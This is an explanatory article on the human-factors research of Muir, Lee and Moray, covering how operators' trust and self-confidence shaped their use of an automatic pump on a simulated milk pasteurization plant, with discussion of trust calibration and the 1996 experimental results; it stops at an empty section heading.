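# Muir's trust studies and the trust versus self-confidence model of automation use

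## What problem did these studies set out to solve?

The trust versus self-confidence model describes how people who supervise automatic machinery decide whether to use it. It grew out of experiments that Bonnie Muir, John Lee and Neville Moray ran on a simulated milk pasteurization plant in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Operators typically had to choose between running a pump by hand, typing in a new flow rate whenever conditions changed, and leaving it to an automatic controller while they watched. Muir asked how much operators' trust in the controller affected that choice. Lee and Moray also considered operators' confidence in doing the job by hand, and concluded that operators tend to use the automatic controller when their trust in it exceeds that confidence.

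An operator may distrust a good automatic controller and leave it off, losing the output or safety it would have added, or trust a bad one and leave it running while the process drifts. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with equipment, later named these errors disuse and misuse. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by John Lee and Katrina See, gives cases of both. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their potential benefit. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. The pilots of an Airbus A320 left the autopilot engaged until it crashed the aircraft.

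In the two accidents, the crews' trust is inferred from what they failed to do. A crew can leave an automatic system on because they trust it, because they are busy, or because they have not noticed the fault. To tell these reasons apart, a researcher has to measure trust separately from behavior, under conditions where the real quality of the automation is known.

### Supervisory control and the question of trust

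Engineers call this kind of work supervisory control. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, defined it as "the human activity involved in initiating, monitoring, and adjusting processes" in systems that otherwise run automatically. The term comes from an analogy with a manager, who gives general directives to staff, who then turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. Here a computer takes the place of the staff. The simplest example in the report is an elevator operator who sees a passenger about to step in and presses the "door open" button to override the automatic closing. Power stations and modern aircraft are more complex examples.

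Sheridan and Hennessy divided the supervisor's work into a cycle of five steps: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening when necessary, and learning from the experience to plan better. Monitoring includes making small adjustments to the controller's target values while automatic control continues, whereas intervening means interrupting the automatic loop. For the pump, the operator chooses a target flow, starts the controller, watches the levels and temperatures, takes over by hand if something looks wrong, and remembers how the pump behaved for next time. Trust matters most between monitoring and intervening, because that is when the operator judges whether the machine can still be left alone.

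In the early 1980s, engineers generally believed that a human supervisor handled unusual situations far better than any computer, partly because nobody could write down the equations and goals for such situations in advance. This gave them a practical reason to keep a person in the role. Bainbridge (1983) found it ironic that a designer may regard the operator as unreliable and inefficient, yet still rely on the operator to take over when a process plant enters an abnormal state.

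Thomas Sheridan, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had suggested as early as 1975 that trust might mediate between people and automation as it does between people. The 1984 report, which came out of a two-day workshop he chaired in Sarasota, Florida, in February 1983, developed the idea. Neville Moray, then at the University of Toronto, was one of the nine experts who took part in the workshop.

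Sheridan and Hennessy argued in their report that a supervisor sees the process through the computer and cannot follow everything that happens in it. What the supervisor can find out about the system's state, especially in an emergency, therefore strongly influences whether he or she trusts it to carry out a command. An operator who lacks that trust spends extra time checking low-level functions, and beyond some point prefers to do the task alone. Sheridan and Hennessy stressed that this behavior depends on the operator's perception of the system, whether or not the system is in fact trustworthy, so an operator may switch off a sound controller that looks erratic.

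They also noted that the field lacked a measure of trust and a theory of it. Measuring an operator's trust would make that person's performance easier to predict, and researchers needed to work out the criteria for trust before they could build a theory. Lee and See count a 1973 experiment by Halpin and colleagues among the laboratory demonstrations that trust is a meaningful concept for work with automation, but a decade later the workshop still treated both the measure and the theory as work to be done.

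In the report, the workshop members expected novices to distrust an unfamiliar system and thought this mostly sensible. But they also cited 1982 research by Wood in which fairly inexperienced operators gave a task to a computer algorithm even though readily available evidence showed that they could do it better and faster themselves. The operators had misjudged their own ability relative to the machine's, and a measure of trust in the machine does not capture their confidence in themselves.

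Sheridan returned to the subject in a 1988 paper on military command and control, after Muir had published her first paper. Sheridan (2019) recalls in *Individual Differences in Attributes of Trust in Automation* that he proposed seven properties that bear on trust: statistical reliability, usefulness, robustness, understandability, how clearly the system shows what it is going to do, the user's familiarity with it, and how much the user relies on it compared with other ways of doing the task. The first five belong to the machine and the other two to the user. Experiments were still needed to find out whether any of these properties changes what an operator does with a pump.

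### The pasteurizer plant

To address the lack of data, Muir used PASTEURIZER, a software simulation of a plant that a person can learn to run in a few weeks of sessions. Jieun Lee (not the Lee who co-wrote with Moray) rebuilt it at the University of Tsukuba for a replication, reported in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020). The details below describe the rebuilt version.

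Raw milk flows into a main vat. A pump moves it from there to a heater, where steam warms it. Past the heater, a three-way valve directs the milk according to its temperature:

- Milk between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius counts as pasteurized and goes to the output vat.
- Milk hotter than 85 degrees has burned and goes to the waste vat.
- Milk cooler than 70 degrees goes back to the main vat for another pass.

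The temperature limits are those of the 2020 reconstruction, and the original plant may have used somewhat different ones.

The operator has to manage milk flow, steam flow and steam temperature, which depend on one another. The software models the heater as a parallel-flow heat exchanger, in which milk and steam travel in the same direction. If the operator speeds up the milk pump without changing the steam, the milk spends less time in the heater and comes out cooler. Milk below 70 degrees has to go round again, but if the operator slows the pump too much, the milk burns.

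The pump also sets the level in the main vat. Operators in the 2020 study were told to keep it at around 500 litres, and if the vat ran empty during the main experiment, the plant crashed and shut down. A pump rate that suits the heater may therefore be wrong for the vat, so the operator has to adjust the steam until one rate suits both. This makes the task hard enough that manual skill matters, and so operators can differ in how well they think they can do it.

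The operator can switch the pump between manual mode, in which the operator types in a new target, and automatic mode, in which the controller adjusts the pump to match the rate at which milk enters the plant. In the 2020 version only the milk pump has an automatic mode, and the operator always sets the steam by hand. John Lee's experiments used a plant with three automatic controllers, so an operator could also hand over parts of the heating, and could trust one controller while distrusting another.

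Performance comes down to one figure:

score = (milk successfully pasteurized ÷ milk pumped out of the main vat) × 100

If the pump moves 1,000 litres in a run, and 900 reach the output vat, 60 return for reheating and 40 burn, the score is 90. Recycled milk lowers the score, as burned milk does, because it counts as pumped each time it leaves the main vat. In the 2020 study, trainees had to stay above 80 for four runs in a row before starting the experiment, which took them between 8 and 17 training sessions.

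In the simulation, unlike in a real plant, the experimenter can program a fault, such as a pump that delivers a flow other than the one requested, and so knows exactly how good the automation is at every moment. The experimenter can then compare operators' ratings with the machine's real performance, and the software records every switch between manual and automatic control.

This control has a drawback, which Sheridan and Hennessy had described before the simulated plant existed. A simplified laboratory task may leave out conditions that are critical in real operations, and its results may not apply to a full-scale plant. They also held that research on supervisory control needs experienced subjects. The long training partly meets that requirement, but the participants in the 2020 study were university students, and the worst that could happen to them was a low score or a simulated shutdown.

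### Trust, self-confidence and use

The experiments depend on distinguishing trust, self-confidence, and use. Trust is an attitude toward the automatic controller. Self-confidence is operators' belief about how well they can do the same task manually. Use is the behavior of switching a function to automatic control. In his doctoral dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), John Lee treated these as separate variables and examined how trust and self-confidence relate to use.

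Trust and use have separate measures. Operators rate their trust on a questionnaire that Jieun Lee translated from Muir and Moray's, answering "To what extent do you trust the pump?" by marking a 100-millimetre line that runs from "not at all" to "extremely high". The software measures use by logging the share of time that the pump spends in automatic mode. The questionnaire's eight other ratings cover matters such as the pump's predictability and the accuracy of its display, but none concerns the operator's own skill. Lee and Moray introduced self-confidence to this line of research by having operators rate that too.

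Not everyone defines trust as separate from use. Sheridan describes it as a person's propensity to accept vulnerability and use the automation nevertheless, and he allows actual use as one way to measure it. This is close to everyday speech, in which letting someone drive your car is a way of trusting them. But the definition would not work for these experiments, because if switching the pump to automatic counts as trusting it, the claim that trust leads to use is true by definition and no result could contradict it.

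Lee and See defend the narrower meaning with a framework from the social psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behavior if circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude and reliance on the machine is the behavior, but other factors also affect whether one leads to the other. An operator may trust the controller and intend to use it, but have no time to switch it on or find that the effort outweighs the benefit. Self-confidence also matters. A skilled operator may keep a trustworthy pump in manual mode, while one who doubts the controller may still leave it running because manual control seems riskier in their own hands.

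### The order of the original work

Muir began her work on trust before Lee and Moray began theirs, although the publication dates of the original papers are misleading about who built on whom. Muir set out her theory of trust between people and machines in a 1987 paper and reported her experiments in her 1989 doctoral thesis at the University of Toronto. Lee and Moray published their first paper, on how trust changes and how operators respond to faults, in *Ergonomics* in 1992. Lee completed his dissertation at the University of Illinois the same year, with Moray as chair of his committee. Their second paper, which has the same title as the dissertation, appeared in the *International Journal of Human-Computer Studies* in 1994.

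Muir's full statement of the theory appeared in *Ergonomics* only in 1994. Her experiments, with Moray as co-author, followed in 1996, seven years after her thesis and four years after Lee and Moray's first paper. Jieun Lee points out that Lee and Moray got into print first, even though they did their work after Muir's and took their trust questionnaire from hers.

The experiments published in 1996 are older than those Lee and Moray published in 1992 and 1994, so they were not a test of that work. The two sets of experiments are also not fully independent, because they share a simulated plant, much of a questionnaire and a senior researcher, Moray. A weakness in any of these could affect both.

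## How did Muir turn a theory of trust between people into one about machines?

Muir based her theory on research about trust between people, since nobody had yet written a theory of trust in machines. She drew on the American sociologist Bernard Barber, who had set out what people expect of those they trust, and on the psychologists John Rempel, John Holmes and Mark Zanna, who had described how trust grows between romantic partners. In her 1987 paper, Muir applied research on trust between people to computer decision aids, and in 1994 she combined the two accounts in a grid that covers both people and machines.

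### What people expect of those they trust

In *The Logic and Limits of Trust* (1983), Barber treated trust as a set of expectations. The broadest is persistence, the expectation that the natural world and the moral order will continue as before. Someone driving across a bridge expects the steel to stay strong and oncoming drivers to keep to their side, usually without thinking about either.

Technical competence is the expectation that another person can do a particular job, as a patient expects a surgeon to operate well. Jieun Lee notes that for Barber such competence could involve expert knowledge, technical facility or everyday routine performance.

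Fiduciary responsibility is the expectation that others will do their duty, even when it means putting someone else's interests before their own. A patient seldom knows enough to judge whether an operation is necessary, and so has to rely on the surgeon not to recommend one for the sake of the fee. Competence and responsibility are separate grounds for trust, because a highly skilled surgeon may fail in this duty and a conscientious one may operate poorly.

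### How trust grows between partners

Rempel, Holmes and Zanna (1985), in *Trust in close relationships*, proposed that trust between partners develops in three stages. The first is predictability, in which one partner notices that the other calls when she says she will, and he comes to expect it. Dependability follows when he stops counting individual acts and concludes that she is a reliable person. To reach that conclusion, he needs some experience of risk, meaning occasions when she could have let him down but did not. The last stage is faith, which concerns situations the couple has never faced, such as a serious illness. Their past does not directly show how she would behave, so his confidence rests on what he believes about her motives, above all that she cares about him.

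*Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems*, a review by Kelly, Boardman and colleagues (2003) for the European air traffic agency Eurocontrol, describes the model as a hierarchy. The focus moves from specific acts (predictability) to personal qualities (dependability) and then to convictions about the future (faith). Predictability and dependability are based on past behavior, while faith goes beyond it.

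The evidence for this model was thin when Muir adopted it. Rempel, Holmes and Zanna had surveyed established couples, and the answers were consistent with three distinct components. Some forty years later, in *A Journey to Understand Trust in Interpersonal Relationships*, Rempel describes the study, which grew out of his undergraduate thesis, as seriously under-powered and its results as preliminary. *The Constructs of Trust in Close Interpersonal Relationships*, a later survey of 605 people, found the same three components. But a survey of couples who already know each other well cannot show which component came first, so the order of the stages was still a hypothesis about couples when Muir applied it to machines. Rempel says there is still little research on how trust develops.

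### The grid

Muir made Barber's expectations the rows of her grid and the three stages the columns. Each cell contains an expectation a person might have and the kind of experience that supports it. She wrote the cells for competence and responsibility as statements about a partner, *j*, that may be a human or a machine. In the competence row, for instance, *j* behaves predictably, has a dependable nature, and will continue to be dependable.

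The table below follows the same logic for the automatic pump on the simulated milk plant.

| Expectation | Predictability (of acts) | Dependability (of the whole machine) | Faith (beyond the evidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | The milk has flowed as physics requires | Physical laws govern the plant, so the same causes have the same effects | Those laws will still hold in next month's runs |
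| Competence | The pump has matched the inflow each time the operator checked | It is a good controller that can handle the whole pumping task | It will cope with an inflow pattern that the operator has never seen |
| Responsibility | The controller has kept to its assigned job in every run | Its designers built it to serve the plant's goals | It will go on serving those goals when something unforeseen happens |

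Muir also reworded the three stages for machines. Predictability became the consistency of a machine's actions in a given situation. Dependability became the extent to which operators can rely on the machine as a whole, rather than on particular parts of it. Faith became the expectation that the machine will perform in future situations that its past behavior does not cover. A new operator might begin by checking that the pump speeds up whenever more milk arrives. After a few weeks, including some runs in which the vat nearly emptied, the operator might regard the pump as dependable and check it less. The operator would need faith to leave the pump in automatic mode during a disturbance that was new to both the operator and the pump.

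One weakness of the grid is its competence row, which borrows its wording from the column headings. A pump that always delivers a tenth less than the operator requests is predictable, so it satisfies the first competence statement while doing its job badly. Rempel discusses the same problem in trust between people. Saying that you trust an enemy to harm you makes sense, but hardly anyone would call that trust, and he now uses "distrust" for confidence that something bad will happen. The table above avoids the problem by stating what the pump does well. Researchers who ask operators about predictability have to remember that a high rating may describe a consistently bad pump.

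The grid does not show how the expectations combine into one level of trust. Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998), in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, describe the model in Muir and Moray's 1996 paper as additive, with six components: predictability, dependability, faith, competence, responsibility and reliability. In an additive model, a high value on one component can make up for a low value on another. This is plausible for small differences, but the designers' good intentions would not make a pump trustworthy if it hardly ever delivered the right flow.

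### Skill, rules and knowledge

Muir divided competence further, using a classification of human performance that the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen published in 1983. Skill-based behavior is smooth, practised and needs little conscious attention, like steering a bicycle. In rule-based behavior, a person recognizes a familiar situation and applies a procedure that has worked before. In knowledge-based behavior, no procedure fits, so the person has to reason from an understanding of how the system works. Barber had already suggested a similar division by mentioning expert knowledge, technical facility and routine performance.

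For the pump, skill means holding the flow steady at its target, following a rule means raising the target when more milk enters the plant, and knowledge means working out what to do when the heater fails in a way nobody foresaw. The automatic pump can do the first two but not the third. An operator may therefore be right to trust the pump in an ordinary run but not in an emergency, and a single rating of trust in "the pump" can hide that distinction. Engineers in the early 1980s kept human supervisors in the plant largely for their knowledge-based behavior.

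### Machines without motives

Competence applies to machines fairly easily, because it makes sense to ask whether a pump can do its job. Responsibility and faith are harder to transfer, because a pump has no interests and doesn't care about anything. In Barber's account, responsible people set their own interests aside. Faith in a couple depends on believing that the other person cares.

Muir adapted the theory by keeping the part of each idea that a machine can satisfy. She reduced responsibility to the expectation that a machine does the job its designers built it to do. She kept the phrase "faith in motives" as a column heading, but her definition of faith in a machine refers only to future performance. The adaptation is most awkward in the part of the persistence row that covers the moral order, where the grid describes humans and computers as acting "decently" and puts the word in quotation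 marks.

This solution makes the categories harder to tell apart. When a surgeon's patient does badly, it matters whether the cause was clumsiness or greed, but when a pump delivers the wrong flow, the operator has little reason to ask whether it was incompetent or irresponsible. The distinction can still apply to some machines. A controller might competently push as much milk as possible through the plant but burn a lot of it because its designers cared only about volume, which is not what the operator wants. On the simulated plant, however, the automatic pump has one simple task that fits the operator's goal, so operators have little reason to judge its responsibility separately.

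Faith has a similar problem. In the competence row, "a dependable nature" differs from "will continue to be dependable" only in tense. Between people the difference is real, since a man may keep his promises for years because it suits him, and stop when it no longer does. A partner who knows his motives can predict what he will do when circumstances change. An operator can predict a machine's behavior in much the same way by knowing its design. One who knows that the controller responds only to the inflow can infer that it will handle a sudden surge of milk and ignore a broken heater. But this inference rests on evidence about the design, so it is closer to understanding than to faith.

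Lee and Moray's 1992 paper adapted the three stages and renamed them. Jieun Lee matches performance to Muir's predictability, process to dependability and purpose to faith. Purpose refers to what the designers intended the machine for. This handles the problem of motives more cleanly than Muir's wording, because it attributes them to the designers, who have motives, rather than to the machine.

Some later findings about couples suggest that a machine's lack of motives matters to trust. Rempel reports a two-year study, published with Paul Miller in 2004, in which changes in trust depended less on what partners had done in a conflict than on how each interpreted it. Trust tended to grow when people credited their partner with good motives even after bad behavior. An operator can't credit a failed pump with good motives. If trust between people depends this much on perceived motives, trust in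 a machine should depend more on its past performance than trust in a partner depends on past behavior.

There is also evidence for Muir's approach. Jian and colleagues pointed out in 1998 that researchers had no empirical basis for assuming that trust in machines and trust in people are the same concept, so they compared the two. Seven graduate students in linguistics and English helped assemble a list of 96 words connected with trust. Then 120 people at the university rated how closely each word related to trust or distrust, with some thinking of other people, some of automated systems and some of trust in general. The lists of the five words closest to trust in each condition contained only seven different words in total. In all three conditions, words that scored high for trust scored low for distrust, with correlations of about −0.95.

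So people use much the same vocabulary for trusting a machine as for trusting a person. But the participants judged words and did not operate a machine, so the study does not show that the two kinds of trust grow or break down in the same way. Kelly and colleagues also found signs that some operators do not think in terms of trust. Air traffic controllers tended to talk about whether a system was reliable, and British reports on a collision-warning tool, including surveys of controllers' opinions, never used the word "trust". Controllers can trust a tool without using the word, but a questionnaire that asks how much faith they have in it may be measuring an idea that the researcher introduced.

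### Three predictions

Muir used the theory to predict that operators' overall trust in a machine would depend more on its competence than on its responsibility. This fits with how hard it is to say what a pump's responsibility is, and with the fact that operators can see the flow but not the designers' intentions.

Muir also predicted that trust in an unfamiliar machine would grow in the order that Rempel, Holmes and Zanna had proposed. Researchers can test this by asking operators at several points to rate the machine's predictability and dependability, their faith in it, and their overall trust. Overall trust should follow the predictability ratings most closely in the earliest sessions, then the dependability ratings, and finally the faith ratings. If faith predicted overall trust best at the start, that would count against the theory.

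Finally, Muir expected operators to choose between manual and automatic control according to how much they trusted the pump. Those who trusted it more would leave it in automatic mode more of the time, and those whose trust fell would take over by hand.

The predictions about competence and the order of the stages compare answers within a single questionnaire, so an operator who tends to mark every line near the top will make all the answers look related. The prediction about control is a stronger test because it compares a rating with behavior that the software records. Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II*, confirmed the importance of competence but found the stages in the opposite order, and a later replication did not reproduce that order either.

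The prediction about control also leaves out the operators' self-confidence, because every cell in Muir's grid describes the machine or the world around it. Lee and Moray added self-confidence later.

### Calibration and the design of decision aids

In her 1987 paper, Muir asked how designers could help users trust a decision aid as much as it deserves. She called this calibration. She did not assume that more trust is better, since an operator who trusts a faulty pump completely is in more danger than one who doubts it. Lee and See define calibration as how closely a person's trust in automation matches what the automation can do. They call trust that exceeds the automation's capabilities "overtrust", which can lead to misuse, and trust that falls short of them "distrust", which can lead to disuse.

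Users can calibrate their trust well even when a machine is imperfect. European air traffic controllers work with Short-term Conflict Alert, a tool that warns them when aircraft may come too close. It has known reliability problems, but controllers came to accept and rely on it. Kelly and colleagues conclude that controllers will trust automation so long as they understand its limitations and can see its benefits.

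Lee and See add two properties to calibration, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. If a pump goes from excellent to poor and the operator's trust rating drops only from 80 to 75, resolution is low. Specificity is how well trust is matched to the right part of the system. If specificity is high, an operator who finds a fault in the pump will doubt the pump but still trust the heater controls.

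Calibration is harder to measure than to define. Lee and See draw it as a diagonal line on a graph, with capability on one axis and trust on the other. This assumes that the two share a scale, but a trust rating marked 70 millimetres along a line is not equivalent to a pump delivering the right flow 70 percent of the time. Researchers can tell whether trust rises and falls with the quality of the pump, but they cannot tell from the rating alone whether an operator trusts it too much.

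Muir's 1987 paper made four recommendations for improving calibration:

- Designers should make it easier for users to perceive how trustworthy the aid is. On the milk plant, a display could show the flow that the pump actually delivers next to the flow that the operator requested.
- Training should adjust the standard by which users judge the aid. Jieun Lee cites research by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people who expected automation to be perfect were liable to stop using it once it made mistakes.
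- Users should be better able to allocate functions between themselves and the machine. An operator who rightly trusts the pump in ordinary runs but not in emergencies gains little from that judgment if the only choice is to leave the automation on permanently or do without it.
- Designers and trainers should find out which aspect of a user's trust is wrong and correct that one.

The last recommendation gives the grid a practical use. An operator who thinks the pump is erratic may only need to watch more runs. An operator who has seen many good runs and believes the pump can handle anything needs to learn what its designers left out. More good runs would probably make that operator's overtrust worse.

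However, making a machine's workings visible does not guarantee better-calibrated trust. For the thesis *Calibrating Trust Between Humans and Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Ingram (2023) had people work with an AI system that classifies images and varied the on-screen information about its decisions. Some displays showed the system's confidence, and a later experiment added a visual cue to how it had reached its decision. People said they understood the system better with the cue, but the overall results on whether such displays improve trust were inconclusive.

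## What did Muir and Moray's experiments find?

Muir and Moray published two experiments in 1996. In the first, operators ran plants in which the accuracy of the pump or its display varied, and rated how much they trusted the pump. They hardly ever used the automatic controller, so the second experiment put manual control at a slight disadvantage. *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023), which reviews studies of this kind, reports that each experiment had six operators.

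### Operators, training and ratings

The participants were men studying engineering, according to Jieun Lee, whose replication followed the original procedure. Both experiments used graduate students, and those in Experiment 1 had experience in process control or thermodynamics. Participants could earn a bonus. Most would already have known roughly what a heat exchanger does, so they were more like real plant operators than most student volunteers are, but less like members of the public using a machine for the first time.

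Operators trained for at least seven sessions and had to reach an average score of 80. They first read a manual describing the plant, then practised running the pump by hand, learned to switch modes, practised automatic control, and finally chose which mode to use. By the start of the main experiment, they had used both modes and were competent at manual control.

In Experiment 1 each operator then worked with nine versions of the plant, for four runs each. After every run they filled in the trust questionnaire. Six of the ratings covered the qualities that Muir thought might make up trust:

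| Rating | What the operator judged |
|---|---|
| Competence | How properly the pump performs its function and produces the flow requested |
| Responsibility | How well it does the job its designers gave it and keeps up the system's volume |
| Predictability | How far the operator can predict its behavior from one moment to the next |
| Dependability | How far the operator can count on it |
| Reliability over time | How similarly it responds when similar circumstances come up again |
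| Faith | How well it will cope with other states of the system in the future |

The other three ratings measured trust in the accuracy of the pump's response, trust in the accuracy of its display, and overall trust in the pump. None of the ratings covered persistence, the first row of Muir's grid. Drzakowski (2005), in *The Effects of Person and Machine Characteristics on Operator Use and Monitoring*, explains that Muir and Moray wanted to study the effects of the situation and treated persistence as a trait that differs from person to person.

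### Wrong flows and wrong displays

The pump in Experiment 1 could have faults in its control, meaning the flow it delivered in response to a target, and separately in its display, which showed the operator the flow rate. Each could be accurate, wrong by a constant proportion, or wrong by an amount that varied at random. Combining the three kinds of control with the three kinds of display gave the nine plants.

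Jieun Lee used these errors in the rebuilt version, and the original ones may have been larger or smaller. With a constant control error, the pump delivered 10 percent more than the target. With a variable control error, the software drew the flow at random from a bell curve centred on the target, with a standard deviation of 2 percent. A pump set to 20 litres per second would deliver between 19.2 and 20.8 about 95 percent of the time. With a constant display error, the display showed 10 percent more than the pump's actual flow. With a variable display error, it showed the actual flow plus a random amount.

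The table shows what happens in each plant when the pump receives a target of 20 litres per second.

| Control | Honest display | Constant display error | Variable display error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Delivers 20, shows 20 | Delivers 20, shows 22 | Delivers 20, shows a figure that strays from 20 |
| Constant error | Delivers 22, shows 22 | Delivers 22, shows 24.2 | Delivers 22, shows a figure that strays from 22 |
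| Variable error | Delivers about 20, shows the true flow | Delivers about 20, shows 10 percent above the true flow | Delivers about 20, shows a figure that strays from the true flow |

An operator who looks only at the display cannot tell some of these plants apart. If the operator requests 20 litres per second, a display with a constant error can show 22 when the control is exact, and an accurate display can show 22 when the control has a constant error. The operator could tell these two cases apart by checking the level in the main vat. When 20 litres per second enter the plant, the level stays steady if the error is in the display and drops by 2 litres every second if it is in the control.

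### Faults that harm the output and faults that do not

A fault harms the output if it makes the milk leave the heater too hot or too cool, or if it empties the main vat. A constant control error can do either. At a loss of 2 litres per second, a vat holding 500 litres would empty in just over four minutes, and the faster flow would give the milk less time to warm up. But an operator who has spotted the pattern can cancel the error by asking for about 18.2 litres when 20 are needed.

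Small random errors in the flow matter less. The temperature of pasteurized milk can be anywhere within a 15-degree band, so a deviation of a few tenths of a litre per second seldom pushes it outside, and deviations in opposite directions tend to cancel over a run. A display error changes only a number on the screen, so it doesn't affect the milk directly, but it causes trouble when an operator believes the number and "corrects" a flow that was already right.

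The operators seem to have handled the faults well. Their average score was 97.3 out of 100, according to Jieun Lee, so the faults cannot have lowered it by more than a few points.

Muir and Moray found that any sign of incompetence in the automation significantly reduced operators' trust, even when it had no effect on the system's overall performance. For both the pump's control and its display, operators trusted the accurate version most, the version with a constant error less, and the version with a variable error least. They gave the lowest ratings to the plant in which both control and display varied at random.

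A likely reason operators trusted the randomly varying pump less is that people can learn a constant error and work around it, but cannot do that with a random error, however small. The damage done by each fault does not explain this order. If the original errors were anything like those in the rebuilt plant, the constant control error was the more serious threat to the milk.

Overall, operators' trust changed very little with experience, though Muir and Moray mention a few exceptions. Jieun Lee describes what appears to be one of them. Trust tended to grow over the four runs when the pump's control was exact or had a constant error, but not when it had a variable error. If a pump always delivers a tenth too much, it is no more accurate by the fourth run, but the operator has learned what to expect from it.

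An operator who thinks about future runs has good reason to trust a pump less after a harmless fault, even though this may look like poor calibration. The operators had to supervise the pump partly through its display, and a display that is wrong in one run could hide a real fault in a later one. The score records only what happened to the milk in a single run, so a designer who checks only the output figures would not see that operators trusted the pump less.

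### Competence as the basis of trust

Muir had predicted that overall trust would depend more on competence than on responsibility, and the ratings from Experiment 1 supported this. Drzakowski reports that competence accounted for 81 percent of the variance in trust (r = 0.90). Adding responsibility to the equation did not significantly improve the prediction. In Jieun Lee's plant-by-plant comparison, responsibility was the better predictor in only one of the original nine plants, which had a constant control error and a variable display error.

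The 81 percent figure is very high for psychological research, and part of it probably comes from the questionnaire. Asking whether a pump "performs its function properly" is close to asking whether you trust it to pump. The ratings also come from only six operators, each with personal habits in using the scale, although four runs per operator on each of nine plants would give 216 sets of ratings.

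The evidence that competence matters more than responsibility is weaker still. Drzakowski points out that the questions about the two were worded almost identically and suggests that this could be why responsibility added so little. Operators who rated one highly tended to rate the other highly too. When two predictors overlap this much, the one slightly more correlated with the outcome accounts for most of what they both explain in a regression, and the other adds almost nothing. According to Jieun Lee, Muir and Moray concluded that both qualities contribute significantly to the meaning of trust.

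Trust fell when the experimenters made the pump or its display less accurate. This is the stronger evidence that trust depends on competence, because it does not rely on comparing two similar questions.

### How far distrust spread

Because the pump's response and its display were rated separately, Muir and Moray could see whether a fault in one damaged trust in the other. They found that distrust in one function of an automatic component reduced trust in another function of the same component. The distrust did not spread to an independent automatic component in the same system, or to other systems.

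The independent component was probably the three-way valve that directs the milk after heating. Jieun Lee says the original operators also rated the valve, but the experimenters found no significant effects on those ratings, which is why the replication asked only about the pump. "Other systems" may refer to the other plants. In the replication, operators were prepared for equipment problems in some plants but not in others, and could judge each plant anew.

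The spread of distrust within the pump may have been reasonable. An operator who asks for 20 litres per second and reads 22 knows something is wrong but cannot tell from the reading whether the pump or the display is at fault. It makes sense to trust both a little less until the vat level shows which is wrong. Operators have no such reason to distrust the valve, because they can see whether it is sending milk the right way, and a bad flow meter on the pump does not affect where the valve sends it.

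So operators may have blamed everything that could have caused the symptom, or a bad impression of one function may have spread to the rest of the component. Testing a pump whose display is obviously broken, for instance because it shows a negative flow, could help distinguish the two explanations. Operators who reason about causes should distrust only the display, whereas a bad impression that spreads regardless should also lower their trust in the pump's control.

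In Lee and See's terms, the operators' trust had fairly good specificity, since they doubted only the part of the plant where the fault was. This is encouraging for anyone running a plant with many automatic controllers, because a fault in one pump need not lead operators to switch off the other controllers. But the valve and pump do very different jobs. Two identical pumps would be a harder test, since an operator might well suspect that the second had the same defect as the first.

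### Trust and the use of automatic control

In their overall summary, Muir and Moray report a high positive correlation between trust in the automation and its use. Operators used the automation when they trusted it and did the task by hand when they distrusted it. But one of the two experiments supported this conclusion more strongly than the other.

In Experiment 1, operators kept the pump in automatic mode only 11.67 percent of the time, according to Jieun Lee. The pump had exact control in three of the nine plants. Even if operators had used automatic mode only in those three, they would have used it there just 35 percent of the time. Something other than distrust of a faulty pump must have kept them in manual mode, even if a wrong display discouraged them in two of the three. They had trained until they could run the plant well by hand, and may have expected to do as well without the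 controller.

Drzakowski explains that Experiment 2 therefore introduced a small penalty for using manual control. Muir and Moray set it high enough to make automatic mode the better choice when the pump was working correctly, but low enough that operators would not hesitate to take over from a faulty pump. Under these conditions, trust and the time spent in automatic mode had a correlation of 0.71, so one accounted for about half of the variation in the other.

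Patton lists correlations from the 1996 paper of −0.16 and 0.71 between trust and use, and −0.41 between trust and monitoring, but does not say which experiment each came from. Drzakowski attributes the 0.71 to Experiment 2, where use was measured as time in automatic mode. The −0.41 probably comes from Experiment 2 too, because Drzakowski describes the monitoring results as part of that experiment. The −0.16 most likely comes from Experiment 1, by elimination, but the exact measure of use behind it is uncertain.

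If that is right, trust had almost no relationship with use in Experiment 1 and a strong one in Experiment 2. The penalty for manual control is a plausible explanation. Without a penalty, the operators stayed with manual control almost regardless of how good the pump was, so their use of automatic mode varied too little for trust to predict it. With a penalty, automatic mode became the normal choice, and operators needed a reason to leave it, which distrust provided.

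Six operators are too few to estimate a correlation precisely. If each operator counts as one data point, the 95 percent confidence interval around 0.71 runs from about −0.24 to 0.97, and the interval around −0.16 runs from about −0.86 to 0.75. These intervals overlap so much that the difference between the experiments could be due to chance. Treating every run as a separate data point would give much narrower intervals but exaggerate the precision, because runs by the same operator resemble one another.

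The correlation also doesn't show whether trust or use came first. Operators may have used the pump because they trusted it, or come to trust it because they had used it and nothing had gone wrong. Patton also cites Sheridan's 1989 suggestion that depending on a machine may increase trust because people want to trust what they depend on. To show that trust leads to use, a researcher would have to measure trust first and see whether use follows.

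Muir and Moray hoped to use trust ratings to predict how operators divide the work between themselves and the machine. But in Experiment 1, the operators ran the plant by hand nearly nine tenths of the time, which an engineer could not have predicted from the trust ratings alone. The engineer would also have needed to know what the operators lost by using manual control and how good they thought they were at it.

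### Trust and monitoring

Operators who left a pump in automatic mode could still choose how closely to watch it. Drzakowski reports that in Experiment 2, operators checked the status of the automatic pump significantly more often when it had a higher fault rate. Muir and Moray also found that operators who trusted the pump more watched it less, as Sheridan and Hennessy had predicted in 1984.

The correlation of −0.41 between trust and monitoring is moderate, with trust accounting for about a sixth of the variation in monitoring. The faults themselves may explain some of the relationship. A pump that often malfunctions lowers trust and also gives the operator more events to look into, so checking would increase even if trust played no part.

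Watching the pump less saves effort as long as it works, but the operators who trust it most will probably be the slowest to notice when it fails.

### The reversed order of faith, dependability and predictability

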